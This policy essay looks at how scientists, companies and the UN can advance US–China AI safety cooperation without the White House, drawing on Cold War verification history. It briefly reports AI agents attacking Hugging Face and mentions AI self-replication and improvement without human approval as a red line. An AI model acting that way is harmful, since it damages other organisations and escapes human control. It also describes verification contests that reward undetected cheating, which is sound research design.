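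Most of the engineering can start before either decision is made. The Institute for Progress proposes that CAISI and the companies form a consortium to build test clusters, which might cost tens of millions of dollars, and later a complete data centre that outsiders can check. In one proposed contest, teams would sign mock agreements about how to use small clusters and win prizes for cheating undetected or exposing a cheat. The institute admits that American involvement could make other governments trust the results less, but it thinks speed matters more. It also wants officials to use the US–China AI dialogue to discuss which methods both sides might accept.

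Before they agree on any limit, the two governments could borrow the design of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests. Each would let the other measure one training run of an old model whose secrets no longer matter much. Both teams would bring their own meters, and the host would already know the correct reading. A mistake would do little harm, and engineers could learn from it what to fix. Trump would have to approve the Chinese visitors, but American engineers could design the experiment and rehearse it among themselves before he decides.

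## What scientists, companies and international bodies can do without the White House

Like American engineers, scientists and former officials can work ahead of the president. They have often proposed ideas years before a government adopted them. In 1986 a private American group set up instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site, although Ronald Reagan's administration obstructed the project. If private citizens could do that during the Cold War, the United States and China might get quite far on AI safety without Trump.

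### Experts who met before the officials did

American and Chinese experts began meeting to discuss military AI in October 2019, four and a half years before the official talks in Geneva. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2, which means the participants don't represent their governments. Brookings runs this dialogue with a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. The teams usually meet in third countries. Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden, has led the American side.

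By April 2024 both teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Biden and Xi agreed to almost the same principle in Lima seven months later. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Kahl said the participants were proud that the presidents had endorsed it.

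It is hard to know how much credit they deserve, since the Western nuclear powers had already made a similar commitment. But Xi accepted the principle only two months after China declined to join the Seoul text. A Chinese team that had discussed it for years could well have helped, though no Chinese official is known to have said so.

The teams also wrote a glossary, comparing the definitions that each government's agencies had published rather than inventing shared ones. The first six terms included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", which are close to the words that Bessent used loosely after Shenzhen. By June 2026 the teams had held 14 rounds and published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Official negotiators could use this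 work instead of repeating it.

Governments may not use the experts' work well. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits the dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva talks of May 2024. But in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the think tank's China centre, called the talks "shambolic" because the two governments came with different expectations about the agenda. The Brookings team had published a list of suitable subjects a month before the talks, including attacks on hospitals and power grids, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes, but it couldn't make officials agree on an agenda.

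R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, sees its unofficial status as an advantage. Governments can adopt its ideas or deny any connection with them, and officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion. However, the dialogue does not bind either government.

The newest work covers subjects that officials have only begun to discuss. In 2026 Brookings published a report on AI risks from non-state actors, a subject that Bessent later suggested for the official talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to extend the Lima promise to other strategic weapons and thinks Track 2 talks could start to define which ones. He also proposes dividing nuclear decisions into steps and looking for AI risks at each step, which could help address false warnings, a problem the Lima statement left open.

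Secrecy limits what experts can do. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, points out that governments may have security reasons to hide what their AI can do in an attack. Former officials can't reveal current secrets, and scholars may never have known them. Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua centre, has acknowledged that tension between the two countries also limited the dialogue's progress.

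### Statements by AI scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading computer scientists from China and the West. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* names three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, among the group's members: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The group first met in England in 2023. In Beijing the following March, it proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

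The scientists met in Venice in September 2024 and asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and support independent research on verification, according to the summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). They met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

Two years after Venice, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up the incident channel, a modest form of emergency preparation. OpenAI's agents probably did more than any statement to persuade them. Neither government has proposed to the other that both adopt the red line on self-improvement, which would burden their companies far more.

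Scientists have also kept up wider cooperation without much help from Washington. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to a list of research priorities in Singapore in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes methods for assessing the risk of loss of control. Over 100 experts also helped Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) summarise the evidence on AI risks in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Bengio, the US government commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) quotes him as calling the refusal "largely symbolic". He is probably right, since findings about how models fail are just as useful to engineers whether or not a government signs the report.

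### What Pugwash changed

Nuclear scientists had tried something similar in July 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They turned the meeting into a regular conference.

At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed putting sealed automatic seismometers, or "black boxes", in both countries to detect underground nuclear tests. In a December letter to Kennedy, Khrushchev offered to accept three of them. The scientists' proposal had given him something to offer, but it did not settle the dispute over inspections. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so the boxes were unnecessary.

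Pugwash may have had more influence on missile defence. From 1964, American participants argued that defences would only lead each side to build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues found this strange at first. As late as June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defensive weapons were moral because they saved lives. By early 1971, the Soviet government wanted a treaty that limited only missile defences.

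The scientists' arguments are only one explanation for this reversal. The United States had announced its own missile defence in September 1967, which gave Soviet leaders a practical reason to want limits, and the system around Moscow had technical problems. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that networks of scientists and activists mattered for Soviet arms control, while many other observers consider their influence negligible. Whatever influence the scientists had, governments still had to negotiate the limits. Their negotiators took two and a half years to reach the 1972 treaty, which allowed each country two defence sites with 100 interceptors each.

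Scientists also met through their national academies. According to Physics Today, discussions that began in 1981 helped persuade Moscow to announce in 1983 that it would stop testing anti-satellite weapons. As with missile defence, the outsiders seem to have had the most effect on a government that was already looking for a reason to stop.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited Reagan to do the same, but Reagan declined. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, set out to answer the Reagan administration's doubts about verification.

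*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) describes how quickly the project began. NRDC proposed it at a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986, and Yevgeny Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had his government's approval within six days. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an American export licence for its instruments in just over a week. The first station opened on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site near Semipalatinsk.

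Both governments then interfered. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* reported that Cochran expected Soviet scientists to be in Nevada by November, but the Reagan administration held up their visas. It also barred them from the proposed station sites unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the government's preferred measuring method. The Soviet government refused these conditions. The Soviet scientists could stay for only seven days, so they helped choose the sites in California, using slides, rock samples and maps.

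After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their stations in Kazakhstan around each of its own tests. A military official flew in to seal the instruments, and transport delays kept the stations off about half the time. The shutdowns did limited damage to the project, which was meant to show that scientists could detect secret tests, because the Americans knew from each shutdown that a test was coming.

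The stations provided early data consistent with Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit. They also showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners run instruments deep inside its territory. In August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests, but it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev that October. The project may have influenced the vote, though Congress had been arguing about testing for years.

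It did not persuade Reagan to stop testing. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) concludes that the main obstacle to further limits was that American administrations did not want them, and that doubts about verification were largely an excuse. Paine worked for NRDC, so he was hardly neutral, but a former Pentagon official said much the same soon after leaving the Reagan administration, adding that some of his colleagues liked the government's measuring method precisely because long arguments about it would delay a test ban.

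The project also depended on governments more than it seemed to. The scientists could manage without Reagan's support, but the Americans needed an export licence from their own government and the Soviet Academy needed Gorbachev's permission. Velikhov could get that permission quickly because he belonged to a small group of Soviet experts whom Gorbachev listened to, according to von Hippel (2013) in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*.

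An American university could try something similar with AI by offering to test power meters in a Chinese data centre. The university would need Xi's approval far more than Trump's, although Trump's officials could refuse the export licence. Even if the meters worked, Trump could decide he didn't want a limit.

### What companies have promised together

American and Chinese developers have signed at least one serious set of promises together. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that point, it would not develop or release the model.

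On paper, companies have promised the kind of restraint against their own interests that they supposedly can't promise, but each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has reached it. A company under pressure from competitors can choose a high limit or raise it later, and the others have no right to inspect its models or penalise it. The commitments are useful mainly because a company has to explain its limits in public, and critics can compare them with its behaviour.

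Published research and open models can spread safety knowledge further. In The Korea Times, Catherine Thorbecke argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other, but each needs to see what the other fears about AI and is doing about it. Companies can provide much of that information by publishing their test results. They can also help each other unintentionally, without either government arranging it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, safeguards on closed American models blocked requests for help from Hugging Face's engineers. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the engineers used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reports.

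But an open model can help an attacker as well as a defender, and publishing one doesn't slow anybody down. Even limited cooperation between two American rivals can fail. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

A real slowdown would be much harder to arrange. Altman and Elon Musk agreed in September with Amodei's call for pacing, the German Marshall Fund notes. But antitrust law discourages American companies from acting on it together, and they can't bargain with Beijing. A Chinese company that joined them without its government's approval would be taking a great risk. Companies can agree on what a careful developer should do, but they have no way to compensate one that loses customers by doing it.

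### The United Nations goes ahead

The UN has a new scientific panel on AI, made up of 40 experts, and a new annual meeting of governments and others called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Bengio has co-chaired the panel, which the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the United States could not block the appointment because no country has a veto in the Assembly.

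The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July, after organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first, which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about growth and adoption. In January, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had suggested that the first two meetings produce a global framework for evaluating frontier models. The UN can write such a framework without Trump, but it can't make American companies submit their models for evaluation.

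Altman and Amodei took their own proposals to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei suggested starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments could then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and finally a global alert system. Altman also asked for fast, shared incident reports. Both men run companies that could afford strict testing rules more easily than smaller competitors could. Delangue warned the Council that the bigger danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI.

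Pakistan's representative worried instead that rich countries would use safety as a reason to deny others technology. Pakistan is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI. If the members adopted common safety tests for the Chinese models they use, those tests could become normal in much of the world without American consent. But so far the organisation looks more like a way to spread AI than to restrain it, and it has no authority over the American companies that make most of the best models.

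Trump has rejected global regulation both at the UN and in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting also describes him calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but mentions no specific safety mechanism.

Some people at the UN want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Edelman doubts this would work, because governments already struggle to keep up with AI and international organisations may be even slower. An organisation of governments would also usually leave out the private companies that build AI.

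### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The first attempt at global nuclear control began with experts too. A committee whose leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, proposed an international authority to own uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear work. President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to a new UN commission in June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto them.

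The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which had none, wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. It also refused to give up its veto. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect, and the Soviet Union continued its secret weapons programme and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

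Stalin might have rejected any plan, so better diplomacy would not necessarily have saved this one. But even with ten supporters, the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, whose programme it most needed to stop. A global limit on frontier models would have the same problem if either the United States or China stayed out.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty began

Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings dialogue, says the dialogue relied on the idea that nuclear norms began between two countries and then spread. The history of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) mostly supports that idea, though a small country, Ireland, made the first move. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously approved Ireland's call for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

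Negotiations then stalled for years, largely because Washington wanted a shared NATO nuclear fleet and Moscow feared that this would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. Johnson dropped the fleet plan, and in late 1966 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the core of the treaty, which was that nuclear powers would not pass on their weapons and other countries would not make or acquire them. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts in Geneva, but left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it.

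Other countries then won a stronger promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and a 25-year limit on the treaty's first term. China, which had tested its own bomb in 1964, denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and did not join until 1992. So the NPT could start without every nuclear power, but it probably needed the two that led the rival alliances.

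Some treaties have worked without the strongest countries. The United States, China and Russia never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, yet it greatly reduced the trade in mines. It worked because well over a hundred countries could give up mines. Few countries have a frontier model to give up, so in this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons.

Amodei's ban on AI-made biological weapons could be negotiated the way the NPT was. American and Chinese officials would first agree on the core, such as a duty to stop developers within their borders from helping terrorists make a virus. Other countries would then bargain over access to safe AI in return for accepting the ban. The Security Council could make the duty binding on all states at once, as it did in 2004 when it ordered them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The United States and China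 can both veto such a resolution, so the American ambassador would need instructions from the White House before the vote.
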